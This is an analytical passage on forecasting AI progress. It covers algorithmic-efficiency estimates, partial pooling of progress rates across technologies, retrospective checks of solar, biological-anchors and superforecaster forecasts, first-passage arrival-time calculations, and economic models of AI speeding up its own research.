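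They started with a small transformer and removed or replaced individual features, such as the method for adjusting its parameters during training. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text with the same accuracy. Most features reduced the required compute by less than a factor of two. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements that the experiments left out, the total was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

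The missing gains appeared when the models got larger. The team trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the standard type of network before transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the fitted curves to the larger training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

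| Change | Estimated reduction in compute at 2023 training budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

Measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain comes from the two changes that help more at larger scales, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in its March 2024 version, credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of nine years of progress. The paper warned that this could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute productively. The later experiments suggest that the transformer did make this easier.

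A 3,360-fold improvement over the eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. If notable models' compute grew 4.1-fold a year throughout, each doubling of that compute came with a 31% reduction in the compute needed for a fixed result. Developers who stayed at a small scale gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress could have been as low as 20-fold for training runs of $10^{16}$ operations, less than the 32-fold improvement from Moore's law over ten years.

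This supports including inputs in the forecast, but the effect is closer to economies of scale than to the accumulated experience that Wright's law usually describes. A small solar factory can benefit from what the rest of the industry learned while producing millions of modules, whereas a small AI developer can copy the transformer but gets only a small part of its advantage without a large training budget. An industry-wide learning exponent may therefore describe the largest developers well but smaller ones badly.

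Measured rates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose a series of transformers keeps the same design but grows larger each year, and each model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer because it activates only some of its parts for each token. Algorithmic progress is zero when measured against ordinary transformers, because the advantage stays at twofold, but about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because that advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress has little meaning without a stated reference algorithm. The price of a fixed task is safer for pooling, since it follows the cheapest available method and needs no reference algorithm.

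The evidence for scale dependence is only suggestive. The largest models in the experiments were tiny by 2023 standards, and small errors in the slopes become large when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The estimated total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and the study covers neither the running costs in AI price data nor the reasoning models that came later.

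### Returns to research

Research effort is another possible input, and it could explain progress without production doing so. Economists often model it with an equation in which ideas become harder to find as a technology improves. With $A$ for the technology's efficiency and $E$ for yearly research effort,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

In this equation $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps and has nothing to do with the pooling weight, while $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. If effort grows at a steady rate $g_E$, the progress rate settles where the two effects balance:

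$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research, plays the same role as the learning exponent in Wright's law. If it is 1, research effort must triple every year to keep AI's progress rate at 1.10. If it is 2, effort must grow by about 73% a year. When effort stops growing, progress continues but slows, and over long periods efficiency rises in proportion to $t^{1/\beta}$.

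Estimating this return for AI is difficult because effort and efficiency have both risen steadily. With such a short record, we can estimate the ratio between their growth rates but can't tell whether one caused the other. We also can't use the size of a field in place of the growth of its effort, because effort can grow slowly even in a large field. In the patent data, the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the differences in predicted rates.

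The forecaster also has to decide what counts as effort. Counting researchers alone would leave out the compute they use for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale can look unimportant in small tests, so limited compute could prevent researchers from discovering it as well as from using it. Adding researchers without more compute might then achieve little. If compute growth changed sharply while the number of researchers stayed on its earlier path, the effect on AI's progress would help show which of the two has been driving it.

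## Have forecasts that held fast technologies near the norm been too slow?

Forecasters were using judgement to shrink steep trends towards a norm long before they had a formula for it. An analyst who sees a cost falling by 15% a year and forecasts 5% a year for the next decade has moved the measured rate most of the way towards some norm, usually without saying which group of technologies it comes from or how much weight it gets. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

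A forecast that turned out too slow counts against shrinkage only if the technology's own unadjusted past rate would have come closer to the outcome. Pulling a rate by a sensible amount towards the norm of the wrong group produces the same kind of error as pulling it too far.

### Solar power and the energy forecasters

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert judgement and trend extrapolation as ways to forecast the costs of six energy technologies. The experts gave their judgements in elicitations, surveys that ask specialists for a range for a future cost. The extrapolations came from four statistical models that predicted cost from either time (Moore's law) or deployment (Wright's law). The team started the forecasts in various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019, at most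 ten years later.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, reports that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' median forecasts were above the actual cost in five cases out of six.

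The models extended each technology's own record without shrinking it toward the norm, and they still forecast too little progress, so caution can explain only part of the experts' error. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social pressure and markets. Pooling would not correct for that, because it can only lower the forecast for a technology that is already progressing faster than its group.

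The gap was much wider for the scenarios that inform climate policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) looked at 2,905 projections of solar system costs between 2010 and 2020 from nine teams of modellers.

| Solar costs, 2010 to 2020 | Fall per year | Progress rate | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 0.03 | 77% |
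| Fastest projection | Under 6% | Under 0.06 | Over 54% |
| Solar's long-run trend | About 10% | 0.10 | 37% |
| What happened | 15% | 0.16 | 20% |

Extending the long-run trend would have removed about half of the average projection's error on a log scale. The other half arose because solar improved faster than it had before.

Pooling solar with Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies would barely have changed its forecast, because its rate of 0.10 was already close to their average of 0.11. The projections that look like a failure of shrinkage were far below that average and closer to the flat long-run record of coal, oil and gas.

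Many of the modellers used Wright's law and then added floor costs, levels below which a price can never fall, and limits on how fast deployment can grow. The modellers did not reach their figures by weighing solar's record against a group of technologies. Way and colleagues explain that many of the models assume perfect foresight and, without such limits, would project solar panels being installed faster than is physically or socially plausible. Actual prices have since repeatedly fallen below the floors. A floor also restricts a forecast much more than partial pooling does, because it eventually sets the progress rate to zero whatever the data show. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* lists outdated data and a failure to use learning curves at all as other possible causes of the slow forecasts.

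The modellers call these outputs projections, not forecasts. Way and colleagues also grant that the same models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. But simple extrapolation was available at the time, and a 2010 forecast based on Wright's law came far closer to solar's 2020 cost than any of the scenarios did.

Social pressure may contribute as much as method to forecasts being too slow. Energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years, which is a progress rate of 0.16, even though solar achieved this in the 2010s. He also warned that prices could hit floors as they fell, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became scarce. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and basic limits on efficiency among the reasons a technology might not keep improving as it has in the past.

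Forecasts for batteries, like those for solar, have been too slow. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Market prices reached that level in 2024. The paper recommends learning curves instead and forecasts $27 for 2050, using a 28% fall in cost per doubling of production. Reaching $27 from the 2024 price requires only about four more doublings, but the 60% yearly growth in production that the paper reports would lead to nearly 18 by 2050. The forecast must therefore assume that production growth slows sharply, even though it extrapolates the fall in cost per doubling.

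One form of pooling has a good record in energy. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues for technologies with little cost data of their own. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, and the method assigns it the range of learning rates found in technologies of that type. When tested afterwards on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method projected cost ranges that overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. It groups technologies by traits other than their speed of progress, and it asks experts about something they can judge reliably.

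Caution has also been justified. Way and colleagues note that carbon capture and storage has not become any cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, despite serious effort. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were overoptimistic, and adjusting them towards a flat trend would have made them more accurate.

### The biological-anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most influential AI forecast of its time. It used biological comparisons, such as the human brain, to estimate how much compute developers would need to train a transformative AI system and when they could afford it. One input was algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, according to the 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is a progress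 rate of 0.26.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, a rate of 0.52.

Cotra also looked at other algorithms. The time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years (0.64). Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields found halving times of 13 to 36 months (0.64 to 0.23), according to a colleague's summary. Cotra's own figure was near the slow end of that range. She argued that the measured rates came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could optimise directly, while nobody could yet do that for a transformative model.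 Such a model might also need progress on several sub-problems at once.

This is informal partial pooling: it combines a short record with a few related ones and deliberately adjusts towards slower progress. Formal partial pooling gives a similar answer for the same 16-month halving time. The table uses seven yearly changes and the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's straight line implies for a rate of 0.52.

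| Forecast of algorithmic progress | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 4-fold |
| Pooled with all 53 plain rates | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| Pooled with the logarithms of the 53 rates | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown's trend, unpooled | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |

Every forecast was too slow, and the unpooled trend came closest. However, halving the rate from 0.52 to 0.26 accounts for less than a third of the gap between Cotra's assumption and Epoch's estimate. The rest comes from the series she started from, which already showed slower progress than Epoch estimated. Pooling that series with a slower group could not have produced a threefold yearly improvement at any weight between zero and one.

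According to the review, image recognition was the wrong thing to measure, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large gains. Progress at the frontier was much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the best-known threefold estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023. That range covers all the years of the AlexNet series, so timing cannot explain the difference. A different measure of the same period would have doubled the starting rate, which is a larger effect than most choices about pooling have.

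The outcome is uncertain for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, close to Epoch's, but progress also depends on the scale of the models. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues' lowest estimate works out to about 1.3-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed. But she was forecasting the largest models, so the faster estimates are the fairer standard for judging her forecast.

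The review is favorable to most of the report. It finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, and that progress was smooth and measurable, as she expected. It draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment, which compared the growth in effective compute (hardware and algorithms together) assumed in a later version of the model with Epoch's data. The forecasts had assumed 3.6-fold growth a year, and the data showed 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The review concludes that this one badly estimated input was enough to make the headline date wrong.

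Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that many of them would want to change it, but the model used a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for treating such inputs as fixed numbers instead of distributions that change over time. An error band would have helped. Under Farmer and Lafond's error law, with the same volatility and an autocorrelation of 0.63, the standard deviation of a five-year forecast from Hernandez and Brown's trend is a factor of about 4.8. A 243-fold improvement would then have been 1.8 standard deviations above the unpooled forecast, which is surprising but not extreme.

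### What superforecasters expected in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to a much larger group in its four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The group included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Among other questions, they forecast how much training efficiency on image recognition would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030.

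Hadshar and the institute later entered the answers into a model from Epoch AI that uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when developers will train transformative AI. Epoch had chosen its own inputs by extrapolating past trends.

| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
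| The same as a progress rate | 0.21–0.46 | 0.35–0.53 | 0.48–1.50 |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI in the model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, which is above the superforecasters' entire range. That range is not a true 90% range for the growth rate, because its ends come from comparing pessimistic forecasts for 2024 with pessimistic ones for 2030, and optimistic with optimistic. Still, even the optimistic forecasts implied slower growth than the historical average.

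Some forecasters cited regression to the mean as their reason for expecting slower progress. One team wrote that a 44-fold gain is hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean", though it allowed that the technology was still young. Others extended the trend to get a 382-fold total improvement by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. The lowest forecasts were based on more specific observations that nobody had submitted a new entry to the public leaderboard for this measure and that researchers seemed more interested in larger models than in efficient ones.

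That last argument complicates the comparison with Epoch, whose input covers language models as well as vision. A forecaster could have been right that efficiency gains on an old image test would stop and still have given a number far too low for AI as a whole. Epoch could also draw on research that appeared after the tournament closed. Hadshar's post also gives a second version of Epoch's range, 0.35–0.75, which widens the disagreement further.

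Growth in spending accounts for the largest share of the 29 years between 2036 and 2065, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Some forecasters thought that the cost of the largest training runs had not risen for several years, and others doubted that companies would profit much from spending more. Their figure of 11% growth a year is an average up to 2050, so a few years of rapid growth cannot refute it. But a budget that more than triples each year grows as much in under three years as it would in 26 years at 11%.

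The superforecasters' overall judgement was even more cautious. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with the superforecasters' inputs, Epoch's model gives 53% and Cotra's gives about 35%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the models, but a forecaster who lowers each input towards the norm and then lowers the result again risks counting the same doubt twice.

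In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. These results are test scores rather than costs, so they don't translate into a progress rate, but the panel's forecasts appear to have been too slow, as the earlier ones were.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted progress that was too fast. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning an AI system that does the job of the best human programmers on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The scenario's team later graded its predictions for 2025 and put actual progress at about 65–75% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive 31 to 35 months after publication instead of 23, around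 the turn of 2028.

A shortfall of a quarter to a third is close to the cut from pooling logarithms, which lowers AI's working rate from 1.10 to 0.84. Pooling all the plain rates lowers it by almost three-quarters, which would have been far too much here. The comparison is loose because *AI 2027* also predicted that AI systems would speed up their own development, so its forecast could have been too fast even if the plain trend held.

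Hans Moravec's forecast failed more completely. In 1988 the roboticist predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. He had estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when machines would match it. Such a forecast can be right about the rate of hardware progress and still fail, because matching the brain's raw speed may not be enough. Shrinking the rate toward the norm would have correctly moved the date later, but it would not have addressed this problem.

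On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for "weakly general" AI has moved later. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every month without the event rules out the earliest dates. The median therefore drifts later unless news moves it earlier, even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A large jump would show that the forecasters had changed their minds, but not that the earlier median was wrong.

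### How many cases are there really?

Five of the six forecasts for Meng and colleagues' technologies were too slow, but this is weak evidence of a pattern. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too slow or too fast, at least five of the six would still have been too slow about 11% of the time. The results were also not independent, because the same policies and markets affected all six technologies over the same decade. Together, they may contain little more information than one or two independent results. Laura Diaz Anadon, the study's senior researcher, cites the single period and the correlated technologies as limitations and calls for more research.

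The AI cases overlap even more, because Cotra and the tournament both relied on Hernandez and Brown's measurements, which form one short series. Nearly all the evidence since then comes from a period that includes April 2024, when, by Epoch AI's index, the best models began improving almost twice as fast. Forecasts made before that change were likely to look slow whatever weight they gave to AI's own record. *AI 2027* came a year after the change and predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasters may extend whatever pace they have just seen, but three or four forecasts are too few to establish that.

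Selection bias makes the slow forecasts look worse as a group than they were. Solar attracts retrospective studies because it succeeded, while few researchers revisit forecasts that correctly expected a technology to stall. Way and colleagues chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers partly for their strong progress trends. In *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Farmer says he distrusts claims about skilled human forecasters for a similar reason, because it is easy to keep the good cases and leave out the bad ones. The same caution applies to cases that favour extrapolation.

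Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suffer less from this problem because they cover both fast and slow technologies. Their only hint of bias is a slight over-optimism at long horizons, so they give no sign that unpooled trends are generally too slow, though fast technologies could differ from the average.

A better test would select technologies by their measured rate at some past date, before looking at what came next, and then plot each technology's later rate against its earlier one, both measured as differences from the group average. A slope of one would mean that fast technologies keep their whole lead and their forecasts need no shrinkage, while a slope of 0.2, about what the batting averages show, would mean that they lose most of it. The existing databases contain enough data to try this, but only five of the 53 technologies are fast, so the result for technologies as fast as AI would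 depend on a handful of records.

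## Can a pooled rate say when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A progress rate gives a date for it only if the forecaster also has a starting point and a threshold on the same scale. If the scale is the cost of a fixed set of tasks, the threshold is the cost at which AI becomes transformative. With $F$ for the factor by which the cost still has to fall and $r$ for the progress rate, the time left is

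$$T = \frac{\ln F}{r}$$

The table applies this to AI's working rate and to the pooled versions of it. The thousandfold fall in the middle is purely illustrative.

| What the forecaster pools | AI's rate | Improvement per year | Years to a 100-fold fall | Years to a 1,000-fold fall | Years to a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.10 | 3.0-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Logarithms of all 53 rates | 0.84 | 2.3-fold | 5.5 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
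| The four hardware rates | 0.53 | 1.7-fold | 8.7 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| All 53 rates | 0.31 | 1.4-fold | 14.9 | 22.3 | 29.7 |

An error of a factor of ten in the threshold moves the forecast date by about two years at the unpooled rate and by more than seven years at the slowest rate. Pooling the logarithms of the rates delays the forecast thousandfold fall by 1.9 years, slightly less than a tenfold error in the threshold would at the unpooled rate. Pooling the rates themselves delays it by 16 years. At the unpooled rate, a delay that long would require a fall about 40 million times larger.

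### Why the late tail is long

Costs fluctuate around their trend, so the arrival date is uncertain even when the threshold is known. Statisticians call the time at which a random walk first reaches a given level its first-passage time. For a random walk with drift and independent shocks, the average first-passage time is still $\ln F / r$. With $K$ for the yearly volatility, its standard deviation is approximately

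$$\frac{K\sqrt{\ln F}}{r^{3/2}}$$

With a volatility of 0.86 and a thousandfold fall remaining, the standard deviation of the arrival time is 2 years at a rate of 1.10 but 13 years at a rate of 0.31. A slower trend takes longer to reach the threshold, which gives the shocks more time to accumulate.

That calculation treats the rate as known. Because the rate is in the denominator, lowering it delays the date by more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward. A range of two standard errors either side of 1.10 runs from 0.50 to 1.70, which puts the thousandfold fall between 4 and 14 years away. When the forecaster pools all 53 plain rates, the 95% range for AI's rate is 0.04 to 0.57, which gives times of about 170 and 12 years. A small part of the distribution lies below zero, where the cost may never reach the threshold, so the average arrival time is infinite and the median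 is more useful.

Farmer and Lafond's error law combines the shocks with the uncertainty about the drift. For the unpooled rate, with eight past changes and an autocorrelation of 0.63, it gives a 10% chance that the cost is below the threshold after about 3.5 years, 50% after 6.3, 90% after 15 and 95% after 22. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the chance would reach 95% after only 12 years.

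### No database contains the threshold

Farmer and Lafond could calculate when solar power might become cheaper than a competitor because solar power and its competitor each have a price for the same product. AI competes with human labour, which also has a price. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

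Price data can't show when transformative AI arrives, even though its arrival looks like a price threshold. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs 3% as much as a human on tasks that leading models can already complete about half the time, which would put AI well past the threshold for those tasks. There is no AI price to extrapolate for tasks that no model can do.

Pooling more technologies doesn't help, because none of their records contains a threshold either. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell roughly 100-million-fold over 38 years, but nothing in the series marks the year when computers became transformative. Cotra tried to find a threshold elsewhere with biological anchors, which compare AI with the brain.

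The choice of threshold can also matter more than any error in measuring it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy those machines, was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone could shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

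### A chance of arrival instead of a rate

Davidson avoids using a threshold by estimating from past technologies the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the probability of an event that has not happened yet. He treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$.

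Applied to AI, the rule gives absurd results. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability $f$, based on how often comparable efforts have succeeded. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after $n$ failures is

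$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

and the chance of at least one success in the next $h$ years is

$$\frac{h}{1/f + n + h - 1}$$

If $f$ is 1/300 and 64 years had passed without success by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is $16/379$, or about 4%. Raising $f$ to 1/100 gives 9%, and lowering it to 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

The reference classes determine $f$. In his shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson puts the most weight on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He gives such a project at least a 5% chance of success within 50 years. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit, because he counts only two good examples in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He gives little weight to other technologies now in development and to famous mathematical conjectures.

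Davidson then repeats the calculation, counting each 1% increase in either total research or the largest amount of training compute as one trial. Because both inputs are growing quickly, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% using research and 15% using compute. His overall estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Like partial pooling, the method combines a group's record with AI's own. But the only part of AI's record it uses is that nobody has built AGI yet, and 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Evidence of rapid progress has no effect. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives it about a 2.6% chance of arriving in the following ten years, whether AI has stagnated since 2020 or improved a thousandfold.

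Davidson acknowledges this and intended the result as a starting point that forecasters could update. He notes that they might justify a much lower probability if they could measure both the distance to AGI and the speed of progress towards it, which are the two quantities a first-passage calculation needs. His method is more useful when the distance is unknown, although the result depends heavily on a subjective choice of $f$.

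### When AI speeds up its own research

A date calculated from a past rate assumes that the rate will continue, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this as a feedback loop and ask whether it could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

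Their estimate has three steps. Raising the efficiency of algorithms by one natural-log unit, a factor of 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point raises effective research effort by some fraction $x$, because better models are more useful to researchers. Finally, efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so one extra log unit of effort eventually produces about one more log unit of efficiency. The loop sustains itself if a log unit of efficiency produces more than one further unit:

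$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x > 0.15$$

Each index point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the figure at about 9%. They take the fourfold productivity gain from Claude that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, and spread that gain over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A twofold gain would raise research effort by only about 4% per point.

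The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the required gain depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several. The table uses their other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
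| 10-fold | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would already be enough. At threefold, 9% would also be enough if all of the fourfold productivity gain had come from the latest nine index points instead of all 16. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Feedback below the threshold can still change when transformative AI arrives. At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so each unit of efficiency eventually produces another 0.56, then 0.56 of that, and so on. Including the original unit, the total is $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3. In the long run, algorithms would improve more than twice as fast as they would without the loop, given the same growth in other inputs.

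METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. METR also warned that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated, and Anthropic's redactions make the finding hard to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI is speeding up research there but said it is hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

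A doubling doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

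A share of the work is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by the middle of the year.

If acceleration did continue, pooling would matter less. Suppose AI's progress rate doubles every three years. The thousandfold fall then takes about 4 years from a starting rate of 1.10 and about 8 years from 0.31, so the gap between the two forecasts shrinks from 16 years to 4.

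### When adoption lags behind capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly its methods improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Most of the economic benefit comes only after people and organisations change how they work, which they do slowly. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

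Firms' experience with AI so far fits this argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

If transformative AI means an economic change, the forecaster has to add an adoption lag to the time calculated from the progress rate. With a 40-year lag, the wait in the thousandfold example is 46 years without pooling and 62 years with all 53 plain rates pooled. Pooling then lengthens the wait by about a third, whereas it more than triples the wait when there is no lag. Models of adoption curves would be better suited to forecasting the lag than any rate of falling costs.

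The electricity comparison works less well for AI companies, which can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. At Anthropic, for example, Claude's share of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Unlike electric motors, cheap and capable AI could also do some of the reorganising that other firms need.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that success in AI research need not carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this, because its feedback loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising code that a computer can test automatically, while economic output depends on "broad" ones. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate without economic growth accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow progress could spill over into broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system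 discovered algorithms that learn from very few examples. How much carries over is an empirical question that can't be answered using test scores for well-specified tasks.

### When compute stops growing so fast

Training compute has recently grown roughly fivefold a year, which requires spending to rise about 3.4-fold a year. If sustaining AI's rate of 1.10 required this growth, spending would rise roughly 2,000-fold over the 6.3 years costs take to fall a thousandfold. A budget of $1 billion would become $2 trillion.

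A slowdown could therefore begin before AI reaches the threshold. Pooling AI with other fast-growing products gives a learning exponent of 0.59. With that exponent, a thousandfold fall takes 7.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year. If compute growth slows after three years to 2.2-fold a year, half its earlier pace on a log scale, the same fall takes 11.5 years.

Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. They also point to political resistance, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending and could change their minds.

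The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall from energy or chip shortages unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since growth towards a limit can look exponential until the limit is close. A better argument for continued growth is that more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute. This second feedback loop could keep AI improving even if algorithms alone could not.

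Better algorithms could also compensate for slower growth in compute, but perhaps only up to a point. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

with $A$ for the quality of algorithms and $T$ for training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, further improvements to algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the largest gains appeared only at large scale, suggest that real algorithms behave partly like this.

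However, developers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they expected to have it. They had little reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale. If compute became scarce, they would have a strong reason to look for such methods, and AI systems could help. Forecasts based on the past link between compute and progress would then overstate how much the scarcity would delay progress.
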